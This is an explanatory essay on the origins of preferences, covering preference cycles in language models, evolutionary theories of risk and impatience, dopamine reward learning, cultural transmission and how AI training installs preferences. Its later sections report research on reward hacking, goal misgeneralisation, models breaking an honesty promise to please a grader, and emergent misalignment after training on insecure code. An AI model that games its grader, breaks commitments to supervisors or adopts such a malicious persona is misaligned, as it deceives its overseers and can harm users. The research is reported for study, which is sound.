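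Wang and colleagues measured consistency by counting cycles. Three options involve three pairwise choices, which give eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles, so an agent that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between the cycle measure and a standard index of capability. More capable models also had stronger preferences and were more averse to tedium.

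The evidence for the decline in cycles is weaker than it looks. Position bias creates cycles, and the researchers did not remove it before counting them because they considered a model whose choices depend on order incoherent whatever the reason. When they excluded the most biased models, the correlation weakened only to −0.60 on the Quora questions, but to −0.25 on the professional tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

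Decisiveness alone also reduces cycles. Suppose an agent has one fixed ranking and follows it in each pairwise choice with probability p. The chance of a cycle among three options is then p(1 − p), which is 25 per cent if the agent chooses at random, 9 per cent if it follows its ranking nine times in ten, and about 1 per cent if it does so 99 times in a hundred. A model may therefore produce fewer cycles because its preferences have become stronger, even if they fit together no better than before. Stronger preferences may also account for the low rate that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models.

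A better test is to check whether noise could explain the remaining cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports such a test on seven openly available models, all much smaller than the leading ones. If an agent has one ranking and its errors are independent, then whenever it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman over the athlete.

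Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several consistent rankings and in effect draws one at random for each choice. Its choices can then be circular, just as a parliament's votes can be even when each member's preferences are consistent. Assuming several rankings often predicted unseen choices better than assuming one. A single ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, but fitting its choices about jokes took about three.

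Chawla and colleagues also found cycles when they asked language models which of two American cities has more people. Some of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers put Denver near the top of the 50 cities, while another put it near the bottom. Cycles can therefore arise without plural values, so cycles in a model's moral choices may not be a sign of plural values either. Chawla and colleagues interpret the cycles about cities as confusion and the moral ones as pluralism, but the choices look much the same. They acknowledge that errors correlated across options could look like a mixture of rankings, and that their fitted rankings describe how the models behave without showing that anything inside the models corresponds to each ranking.

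## Explaining preferences by natural selection

A dog's choices can show that it prefers meat to lettuce, but not why it does, or why it has preferences at all. Natural selection could have given the dog only fixed responses, each linking one situation to one act. To explain why it didn't, economists who study this question compare evolution to the owner of a firm.

Robson and Robalino treat evolution as a principal and the creature as its agent. In economics, a principal might be a business owner who knows less than her manager about the daily business and cannot see how hard he works. She therefore pays him according to results and leaves the decisions to him. Evolution "knows" that fat is nourishing only in the sense that creatures with a taste for fat left more descendants, over so many generations that the taste became standard. The creature can see things that its ancestors' history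 could not have prepared it for, such as which tree is in fruit this morning. A utility function passes on the ancestors' experience and leaves the creature free to act on what it sees.

In one model, a creature divides its time among several foods and looks for each in one of several places. If the chances of finding each food in each place never changed, natural selection could fix the whole routine, and the creature would need no preferences. But suppose that berries grow mainly on the north slope in half of all years and on the south slope in the rest, and that a search succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the right slope and 20 per cent on the wrong one. A creature born to go north would succeed 40 per cent of the time, while one that likes berries and can see where they grow would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Berries have the same value to a growing body every year, so the creature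 can usefully inherit a liking for them.

One could still imagine a creature with the right response to every situation built in. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe such an automaton, which gets a utility of 1 from the best act in its circumstances and 0 from any other. They suggest, though they call the argument speculative, that an animal that can draw inferences is likely to be more efficient than one that carries an immense list of instructions. Human tastes depend a little on circumstances, since a cold drink is pleasant when we are too hot, but far less than the automaton's would.

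### Why creatures do not simply want offspring

Rayo and Robson hold that if selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, a creature born with all the information in its ancestors' history would ideally want descendants. It would eat because it understood nutrition. People are not born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system makes for healthier children, but such mates appear to smell good to them.

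A creature without this knowledge might try things out and count its offspring. Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these probabilities swapped. A creature tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more, and picks at random if they tied. It sees A do better with probability 4/9 and a tie with probability 4/9, so it commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. Since A gives 5/3 offspring on average and B gives 4/3, this creature averages 14/9, which is less than the 5/3 averaged by a creature born preferring A.

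The difference is only about 7 per cent, but it compounds. After 100 generations, the type born preferring A will have grown by a factor of about a thousand, or (15/14)^100, relative to the type that experiments.

The example favours the experimenter by assuming that it can try each option without any loss. Even after three such trials of each option, it would choose A only 79 per cent of the time. In a stable population, a couple leaves two surviving offspring on average, so a real animal would finish breeding before it learned much. It can learn far more quickly which foods are sweet, and a taste for sweetness lets it use the results of its ancestors' much larger experiment.

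*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models how strong such a taste should be. A creature can accept or refuse something, such as a risky meal, and then either succeeds (by surviving to breed, say) or fails. It estimates how much eating would change its chance of success, and its estimates may be systematically wrong. Success gives it a utility of 1, and eating may give it some further utility, y. It eats if y plus its estimate is greater than zero. The best value of y makes the creature undecided exactly when eating would, on average, make no difference to its actual chance of success. If the creature already judges such borderline cases correctly, the best y is zero, so it does not need to enjoy eating.

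Suppose the true change in its chances is 0.1 plus half of its estimate. Eating then makes no difference when the creature believes eating would lower its chances by 0.2, so the best y is 0.2. The creature may well overrate food most of the time, since if its typical estimate is 0.6, the true change is only 0.4. But a taste for eating changes what the creature does only when it is close to undecided, and then its estimates are too pessimistic. If its estimates were less informative, so that the true change was 0.1 plus a tenth of the estimate, the best y would be 1, and the creature would eat almost regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which we can put off for only a few seconds. We are unlikely ever to have good evidence that we should put it off for longer.

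The pleasure of eating a steak therefore corrects for mistakes the creature would otherwise make, and need not match how much steak contributes to survival. For example, a creature that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it does not also need to enjoy courtship for its own sake.

The same model can explain temptation. Someone who judges a hunting trip too dangerous is probably right, because the dangers are recent and visible, but a judgment that food is plentiful enough to leave a steak uneaten is less reliable, because famine may come after many good years. A strong taste for steak would make people eat when they should, but it would also send them on bad hunting trips. If they instead find it unpleasant to leave a steak uneaten in plain view, they will eat it without becoming reckless hunters. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why we put the cashews away before dinner.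 So selection can favour a preference ranking that changes with the options in view, even when those options give no information about what will be available later.

Rayo and Robson treat the fall in births as countries grew richer as evidence that people value goods other than offspring. The fall shows that people do not turn all their extra resources into children, but offspring may still be part of human utility. The utility function in Rayo and Robson's main theorem includes them, along with a separate term for the creature's acts. Contraception also lets people satisfy an old taste for sex without having children, so selection may in time favour a more direct desire for children.

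### Efficiency and its price

The firm analogy rests on the assumption that a creature can act on a ranking without using too many resources. The efficiency that Spurrett claims for rankings depends on comparing very different things. Drinking at a waterhole may expose the creature to predators, and choosing a safer meal may mean missing a mate. No concrete quantity such as calories can serve as the scale for these comparisons, because food may be scarce at one moment and water or time at another. The comparisons therefore need a more abstract scale, which is utility.

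The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that most animals don't need preferences. Signals from the outside world are often deceptive because other creatures benefit from deceiving, but the parts of one body share an interest in its survival, so signals of hunger and thirst should be honest and easy to read. A fairly fixed order of drives could then be enough to guide behaviour. Spurrett replies that bodies are less harmonious than this, since genes within one individual can have conflicting interests and parasites have interests of their own. Even honest signals can be hard to interpret. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one on the human nose, but the lips have almost none, so a body has to combine many uneven readings before it can tell whether to look for shade.

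This dispute is partly about words, because Sterelny wants to explain desires that represent goals, while Spurrett's preferences need only represent how good an action would be. A drive that registers how urgent a need is, and that the animal compares with other drives, does much of what Spurrett says a preference does. Sterelny and Spurrett still disagree about how far animals can rely on a fixed order of drives. Herring gulls, for example, choose which eggs to brood by size, shape, position, colour and visual texture, which would be hard to do using only a fixed order of drives.

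Ranking also has costs, as Spurrett concedes, and selection can build it only if mutation can reach a suitable design. He expects these limits to leave real preferences partial and inconsistent in several ways:

- Nervous systems save capacity by registering how far something departs from a shifting baseline, so an animal's sense of value will be relative as well as noisy.
- An animal may choose between foraging and resting before it considers any particular meal, and so never compare the best meal with the best resting place.
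- Some responses, such as those a newborn needs in order to feed, may be so urgent that they skip comparison altogether.
- Different parts of the brain may keep their own rough versions of the same values. An addict who has given up a drug may still find his eyes drawn to signs of it.

These disadvantages make the explanation harder to test, because researchers can use them to explain away almost any failure to find the predicted ranking. The explanation is more informative when it predicts a particular form of preference, as it does for risk and delay.

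### Risks that everyone shares

Suppose each member of a population leaves either one or four offspring, with equal probability, and then dies. If each member's luck is independent, about half the population has four offspring in every generation, and the population multiplies by the average, 2.5. If everyone shares the same luck, the population multiplies by 1 in bad generations and by 4 in good ones. A bad generation and a good one together multiply it by 4, so in the long run it only doubles per generation.

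A type that always leaves 2.2 offspring therefore outgrows the type that takes the shared gamble, but not the type that takes the independent one. After ten generations, one founder has about 9,500 descendants under independent risk, 2,700 with no risk and, typically, 1,000 under shared risk. Under shared risk, the average across all possible histories is also about 9,500, but a few very lucky histories account for most of it.

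Robson drew the general conclusion in 1996 that selection favours the highest average number of offspring when risks are independent, and the highest average logarithm of that number when risks are shared. A creature shaped in this way would treat two gambles differently if others shared the risk in only one of them, even if its own chances were the same in both. Standard expected utility theory, applied to a creature's own outcomes, does not allow this.

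*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) shows that a population grows fastest if its members differ in how much shared risk they accept, so the earlier result does not imply that everyone should avoid such risks. In the example, if about three in ten members of a type take the shared gamble and the rest take the sure 2.2, the type grows by a factor of about 2.245 per generation, slightly faster than if all of them took the sure 2.2. The type benefits from the gamblers in good generations, and its losses in bad ones are limited because most members played safe.

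Robatto and Szentes challenged Robson's result in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017). They modelled births and deaths as happening continuously and found that shared variation in their rates does not reduce long-run growth. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain why the two results are compatible. Suppose a population stays the same size in half of all periods and quadruples in the other half. On average it doubles each period, just like a population that grows steadily at the average of those two growth rates. But it grows more slowly than a population that has the same average number of offspring without the shared risk.

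In the simplest continuous model, newborns can breed at once, but real animals have to grow up first. Robson and Samuelson show that if creatures cannot breed before a certain age, shared variation in fertility again slows population growth. The original prediction therefore often holds, but some kinds of shared risk can be beneficial. When changes in conditions are rare, shared variation in the fertility of the young speeds up growth, and so does shared variation in death rates at any age. Robson and Samuelson conclude that people should seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them when old, which would fit a tendency to move out of stocks later in life.

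Oprea and Robalino (2024) tested it with a game, in experiments that Robson and Robalino describe. A player stacks up to 50 boxes, and then a laser fires at a random height. If it misses the stack, she earns money for every box, and if it hits, she earns nothing. Stacking 25 boxes gives the highest average earnings. Playing alone, people stacked 19.5 on average, so they were somewhat averse to risk. The researchers then changed how a player's luck was related to that of 30 others:

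| Version | What changed | Result compared with playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Her choice set everyone's stack, and all faced one laser | Less risk |
| Same direction | She chose only for herself, but all faced one laser | Less risk |
| Opposite direction | Her stack hung from the ceiling, so she tended to win when others lost | Slightly more risk, possibly by chance |

A dislike of gambling with other people's money may explain players' caution in the leading version, but it can't explain why they were also more careful when they chose only for themselves. The hanging stack helps rule out imitation, because players could still see the others' choices but were no longer more cautious.

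The effect is small. In the leading version, the measure of risk tolerance fell from 0.738 to about 0.726, or roughly a fifth of a box, though Robson and Robalino note that the gap between men and women is similar in size. The experiments also can't show where the attitude came from. Someone who likes to come out ahead would prefer to win when others lose, whether she inherited that liking or learned it. And sharing luck with 30 strangers has almost no effect on the growth of a large population, so the theory fits only if a habit that evolved for large groups carries over to small ones.

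### Impatience

Suppose a creature can have one offspring this year or wait and have more next year. If it waits, it may die first, and if the population is growing, an offspring born next year will be a smaller share of it than one born now. If the population multiplies by λ each year and the creature survives the year with probability S, one offspring now is worth λ/S offspring next year. With 1 per cent growth and 98 per cent survival, that is 1.01/0.98, or about 1.03, so the creature should discount next year's offspring by about 3 per cent, roughly the growth rate plus the death rate. If food helps it to reproduce, it should discount the benefit of later food in the same way.

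Robson and Robalino argue that patience could make a difference to hunter-gatherers even if they could hardly save food. Adults gave the young a great deal of food, and the young in turn fed others once they had learned to hunt. People also owned things that last, such as bows, and could put more or less effort into making them.

If growth and survival are constant, this derivation gives a fixed discount for each year of delay. This explains why a creature would be impatient, but not why people and other animals change their minds as a reward comes closer. Spurrett suggests that these reversals may occur because nervous systems encode delays, like other quantities, in relative terms. The reversals would then be a side effect of efficient encoding and have no benefit of their own.

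The theory also predicts less impatience than most estimates find. Over the 1.8 million years that Robson and Robalino consider, the human population must have grown by close to zero per cent a year on average, or there would be far more of us. That leaves only mortality to explain impatience, and they put mortality from ordinary accidents and disease at about 2 per cent a year. Most estimates of impatience from outside the laboratory are higher, at up to about 5 per cent, and laboratory estimates are often higher still.

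Robson and Robalino's solution uses birth rates among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. If women had children at the Ache's peak rate from 15 to 45 and nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. Since it did not, deaths must have cancelled the growth. If the risk of death had been the same at every age, selection would have favoured a discount rate of 5.5 per cent. Robson and Robalino attribute the missing deaths to catastrophes, such as one that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and kills 97 per cent of people. It would add about one percentage point to each person's yearly risk of death but reduce long-run growth by about 3.5 points, because it hits everyone at the same time.

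This example shows that a rate of 5 per cent is possible, but it assumes a catastrophe about every hundred years in order to reach that figure. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago, but one collapse is little evidence of how often such collapses happened. Local disasters may have been common, but their effects would tend to average out across the species. Deaths in infancy could also have kept the population down, and they would not have made adults more impatient, because they reduce the value of a birth this year and a birth next year equally.

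### How such explanations go wrong

It is easy to find an evolutionary reason for a preference we already know people have. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson suggested that Robson's result may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. This is reasonable, but people might also fear a plague more because it is unfamiliar, or because nobody would be left to help them. Later theory makes the suggestion less secure. A sudden disaster that kills many people together slows population growth more than the same number of separate deaths, but rare shifts in a shared death rate can speed growth up. Someone could therefore derive either more or less worry about war, depending on how they model it.

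Flexible preferences give theorists still more freedom. Robson and Robalino show that a type that can observe its environment and adjust its attitude to risk will outgrow one with a fixed attitude. That is probably true of many real animals, but it lets a theorist explain caution in one place and daring in another by proposing a suitable difference between the two places.

Some preferences may never have been useful. Moths, for example, may use the brightness of the sky to keep themselves upright, and lose their bearings near a lamp. If so, selection favoured a way of steering, and their apparent preference for lamps is a by-product. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest instead that moths have something like a utility for flying towards light, which brings them into contact with other moths. Spurrett mentions the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument that selection does not generally maximise fitness,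 so anyone who claims that a trait is the best possible solution needs evidence for that particular trait.

An explanation by selection is stronger if it predicts something its author did not already know, and if we can say what would count against it. The shared-risk theory would be weaker if Oprea and Robalino's players had taken more risk when everyone faced one laser. Samuelson and Swinkels's account would be weaker if built-in tastes were strongest where animals can easily learn the consequences of their acts. It would count against any claimed adaptation if the preference did not vary with inherited differences, if it failed to increase reproduction under conditions like the ancestral ones, or if related species had it without ever having faced the problem it supposedly solves.

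Robson and Robalino propose a test of this kind for impatience. If a population's long-run growth is near zero, high mortality must accompany high fertility and should favour impatience. In a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Sweden was one of the most patient long-settled countries and Egypt was impatient. If estimates of births and deaths over the last few thousand years showed that Sweden's ancestors died younger and had more children than Egypt's, that would be evidence against the theory. The opposite finding would be weaker evidence for it, since parents who live with early death may also teach their children not to wait.

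## Explaining preferences by learning, culture and training

Natural selection may explain why monkeys like fruit juice, but not why one monkey reaches for a lever whenever a small light comes on. That monkey acquired its preference in a laboratory over several days. To explain such a preference, we need to know what the individual experienced, which options it had, who it spent time with and, if it is an artificial system, what its developers trained it on.

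### New tastes and new information

Suppose Anna wanted for years to move to the capital but now prefers to stay in her home town. The reason may be that she heard rents in the capital have doubled. In that case, she still wants a comfortable life and has only changed her belief about where to find it. Her preference for the capital was derived, meaning that it depended on another preference and a belief. A fundamental preference does not depend on any other preference.

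One way to tell whether Anna's tastes have changed is to correct her belief about rents and change nothing else. If she starts packing when she hears that the report about rents was wrong, she wants the same things as before.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a related test on rats in 1981. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away and put the rats off the pellets by giving them a nausea-inducing drug after they ate them. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed it less. It no longer delivered pellets, so they could not have learned from pressing it that the reward was now unpleasant. Their preference for pressing had depended on their taste for the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing even after they had been put off the pellets.

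News can change fundamental preferences too. A sociable man who learns that his brother has died may lose his taste for parties, although he has learned nothing new about parties. So a change in preference that follows news is not always just a change of belief.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we never need to suppose that fundamental tastes change. On their account, people who gave up shoulder pads still wanted to look distinguished, but shoulder pads no longer had that effect. This is a useful caution against inventing a new taste to explain every new purchase. But an ingenious enough economist can find a fixed taste behind any change. To explain heroin addiction, Stigler and Becker supposed that people want a commodity called euphoria, which becomes harder to produce the more they have already consumed. Since heroin acts directly on the brain, it seems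 simpler to suppose that it changes what people want.

### Learning from reward

Suppose an animal stores a value V for a cue such as a light. Each time the light comes on, the animal replaces V with V + a(r − V), where r is the reward that follows. The learning rate a is a number between 0 and 1, and r − V is the reward prediction error, the amount by which the reward exceeded what the animal expected. Suppose V starts at 0, a = 0.1 and r = 1. After one trial V is 0.1. The next error is 0.9, so V rises by 0.09 to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after ten trials V is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. If the light then comes on without a reward, r is 0, the error is about −0.65, and V drops to about 0.59.

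This rule explains an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, even though food follows the sound every time. The light already predicts the food, so the rat has no prediction error to learn from.

In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events that unfold over time. Their error at each moment is r + γV(next) − V(now), where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and an animal has learned that juice worth 1 follows a light. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the predicted value rises from 0 to 1, an error of +1. When the juice arrives, the animal gains 1 but the prediction falls from 1 to 0, so the error is 0. If no juice arrives, the prediction still falls to 0, but the animal gains nothing, so the error is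 −1.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reported almost exactly this pattern in monkeys. At first, most of the dopamine neurons recorded fired a short burst when the monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light that came before the juice and no longer at the juice itself. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

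Dopamine neurons' activity could match the prediction-error formula without causing learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a direct test by Steinberg and colleagues, who artificially stimulated these neurons in rats and found that this removed blocking, so the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer experiment that favours the prediction-error explanation over the possibility that stimulation simply makes the reward seem better.

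But the original account is probably too simple, according to Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*. The basic model doesn't predict that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though a modified model can. What dopamine neurons signal also depends on where in the brain they project, and many don't signal errors about value. Some respond when an animal gets a different reward of the same size. Dudhabhate and Costa think the most serious challenge is evidence that dopamine supports learning without any reward, because the error then cannot be only about value.

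The learning rate can't be chosen freely, because it depends on the time between rewards. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. In the simple rule, V reaches 0.65 in 10 trials if a is 0.1 and in about 105 trials if a is 0.01. To match these results, a would have to grow roughly in proportion to the time between rewards. An investigator who counts an animal's past rewards but ignores the time between them will therefore misjudge how much it learned from each.

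Burke and colleagues explain this with a rival theory, in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for what came before it. New evidence also supports the error model. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that Naoshige Uchida's group found a circuit in mice, made up of two types of neuron, that approximately computes Sutton and Barto's error, even in mice with no training on the task. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival theory, replies that the finding doesn't rule it out. On either theory, a cue that meant nothing to an animal acquires value because of what followed it. Neither theory explains why juice is rewarding to begin with, which still needs an explanation by selection.

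The monkey may care about the light only as a sign of juice, so a learned value need not be a fundamental preference. If the monkey stored only V, making the juice unpleasant would not affect its response to the light until it had been disappointed a few times. But Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine responses change immediately when experimenters devalue a particular reward. So some of what looks like a stored taste for a cue depends on an up-to-date estimate of what the cue leads to.

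### Closed doors, new reasons and other people

Anna may have changed her mind without learning anything new about the capital or having any rewarding experience at home. Perhaps the railway closed and she could no longer leave. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described preferences that narrow to fit what is available, through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. These are now usually called adaptive preferences. Elster distinguished them from the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content. His title comes from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox, however, changes its belief about the grapes and may still like sweet ones as much as before.

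Reopening the railway would test whether Anna's preference for staying is adaptive. If it adapted to the closure, it should weaken once she can leave, whereas a preference she formed by trying both places should survive. We can't learn this from her choices while the line is closed, because she has only one option. If she still wants to stay after it reopens, we can't be sure that the closure had no effect, because she may have bought a house and made friends in the meantime.

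In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Christian List treat an option as a bundle of properties, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. The agent's ranking of bundles is fixed, but her preferences between options change when different properties start to motivate her. Suppose Anna can live in the capital, where pay is better, or in a town close to her parents. She has always known both facts. At 25, only pay motivated her, so she preferred the capital. At 40, after long talks with a friend about old age, being close to her parents motivates her too, and she may now prefer the town.

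Their theory is testable because it implies that an agent's preference between two options must stay the same if neither has the newly motivating property. So Anna should now think better of other towns near her parents, but her ranking of two distant cities should not change. Reopening the railway should make no difference either. Without such a test, the theory is too easy to apply, because we can always name some property that might have become salient.

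Anna may also have picked up her preference from the people around her. In a model Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published in 2001, parents try to pass on their own trait, and if they fail, the child copies a random member of the population. Suppose 20 per cent of people have a trait and pass it on directly half the time. Their children then acquire it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 per cent. If parents without the trait succeed only a quarter of the time, 0.75 × 0.2, or 15 per cent, of their children acquire it by copying someone else. The trait's share in the next generation is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 24 per cent.

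If both groups of parents had been equally successful, the share would have stayed at 20 per cent. Bisin and Verdier argue that parents in a minority have more reason to try to pass on their trait, since their children are unlikely to pick it up elsewhere, and that this can keep minorities from disappearing. Everyone in the model has the same number of children, so a preference can spread this way without any reproductive advantage. This will matter for forecasts over very long periods.

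If Anna got her preference from other people, preferences like hers should vary with the company people keep, even when they face the same rents, wages and trains. Researchers can look for this in adopted children or in students with randomly assigned roommates. Unlike learning from the options' rewards, copying can happen before a child has tried any of the options. Parental approval complicates the comparison because it is itself a reward. It would help to know whether the child keeps the preference when nobody is there to approve.

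### Why a training reward need not become a goal

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for neural networks, a program scores each action and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely in similar situations and low-scoring ones less likely. The score affects only the adjustment, so the network need not receive the score as an input or contain anything that represents it.

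Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, used this to argue against the common assumption that a capable agent trained by reward would end up wanting reward. For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the presses do not strengthen thoughts about it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would teach it to care about the button and neglect the rubbish.

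Turner answers the objection that training favours agents that get a lot of reward. He argues that training equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for reproduction without producing creatures that care mainly about reproducing.

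Experiments with a video game called CoinRun showed that when two things go together in training, an agent can learn to pursue the wrong one. The only reward in the game is for collecting a coin, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues something other than what its designers intended. The agents were not entirely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere.

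Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not worked out what would happen to a network first trained on large amounts of text. Such a network may have learned about graders and rewards before anyone rewards it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about them from the start. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he accepts this point and says he thinks pursuit of reward is more likely than he used to. But he maintains that most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, does not show that a model values the reward itself.

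### Which preferences training installs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied a test like the one for Anna's rents to language models. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that graders (the automated processes that score a model's outputs) reward one style of code while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. They then checked whether each copy's behaviour followed its new beliefs about what graders reward.

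The documents had to describe two opposed parties. In early trials they described only one, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its style when it learned that European law required the change, because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law.

The researchers used this method on copies of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late copy broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that they reward honesty. An earlier copy broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, the models also tended to become more sensitive to the grader as training went on, though unevenly, while their preferences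 between other parties changed comparatively little.

This is good evidence that reward training can make a model care what its grader wants. It doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The promise test also doesn't meet Turner's standard, because finishing the task and pleasing the grader went together. To meet it, an agent would have to choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. A transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out by hand comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, the model saw that the grader rewarded even ones, and it gave an even one.

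Developers can also install a preference by accident when the training examples are imbalanced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three small models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied the share of answers from each group in steps of 10 per cent. On the questions covered in training, the models favoured the larger group's answers even more than the examples did. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this effect.

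The training method affected how easily the researchers could undo a model's leaning. When a model learned by imitating example answers, a roughly even mixture of examples returned it to neutral from any starting point. Training on pairs of better and worse answers required a clear majority of examples from the opposing group. With a third method, which rewards a model for the better of its own attempts, some models never returned to neutral, whatever the mixture. This is probably because a model that always gives the same answer never produces the alternative, so it is never rewarded for it. Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models acquired these leanings when they learned from a larger model's answers to other tasks that included no opinion questions. This resembles cultural transmission, except that the answers the smaller models copied were apparently unrelated to the leanings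 they acquired.

Training can change a model's behavior far beyond what the examples cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other things. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behavior disappeared. So what the model learned depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its content.

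*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation based on personas, the characters that a language model can play. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present before the extra training and seems to carry a malicious persona. Suppressing the pattern during training reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had never seen the bad examples raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. On this account, the insecure code made the model more inclined to play a character it could already play, rather than creating a new one.

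Narrow training can change a model's whole character, even when a narrow change would be enough. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that the broad change is easier for the training procedure to find. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the change varies a good deal between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which answers will become misaligned.

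### How attribution goes wrong

Collecting coins can be weak evidence that an agent wants them, even if it was rewarded for collecting them. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got 59.13 per cent of the coins after they were moved, but a baseline agent got 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It would also be a mistake to conclude from Turner's argument that an agent never pursues its reward. Whether it does depends on what it could already think about when training began, and has to be tested for each agent.

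People can also mistake something in an agent's past for the cause of a present preference because the two are similar. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested may avoid giving unwelcome honest answers because earlier training rewarded flattery, but the experiment did not test this, since it compared finished models without varying their training. Some of the models' other preferences, such as their liking for leisure questions, match no obvious training aim, so a match may sometimes be a coincidence. A daughter who is thrifty like her mother may have learned it from her, inherited it genetically, or become thrifty by growing up in the same poor district.

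Better evidence comes from changing only the suspected cause, as Betley and colleagues did when they kept the code the same but changed its stated purpose. Even then, general tests can miss the effect. *Knowingly Wrong* describes models that, after further harmless training, behave well in general tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original bad examples.

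## Finding where preferences are stored in bodies and brains

Learning to reach for a lever when a light comes on physically changes a monkey's brain, and the change lasts while the monkey sleeps. The physical arrangement that stores a preference is called its encoding.

Suppose someone claims that a certain cluster of cells in a dog's brain encodes its preference for meat over lettuce. We can test the claim in three ways:

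- Prediction: the state of the cluster should tell us which food the dog will take.
- Change: if the dog falls ill after eating meat and goes off it, the state of the cluster should change too.
- Intervention: if we alter the cluster and leave the food alone, the dog should choose differently.

A structure can pass some of these tests without encoding a preference. The dog's saliva may predict its choice and dry up when the dog stops liking meat, but draining the saliva would not make the dog prefer lettuce. Blocking the dog's nose might leave it indifferent between meat and lettuce, even though the nose doesn't store the ranking. An intervention is therefore most convincing if it shifts choices in the direction the claim predicts while the animal can still detect the options, tell them apart and reach them.

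Recordings from neurons are also limited because they pick up passing activity. A neuron that fires when juice appears may show where the brain is using a preference, but the preference could be stored in connections elsewhere.

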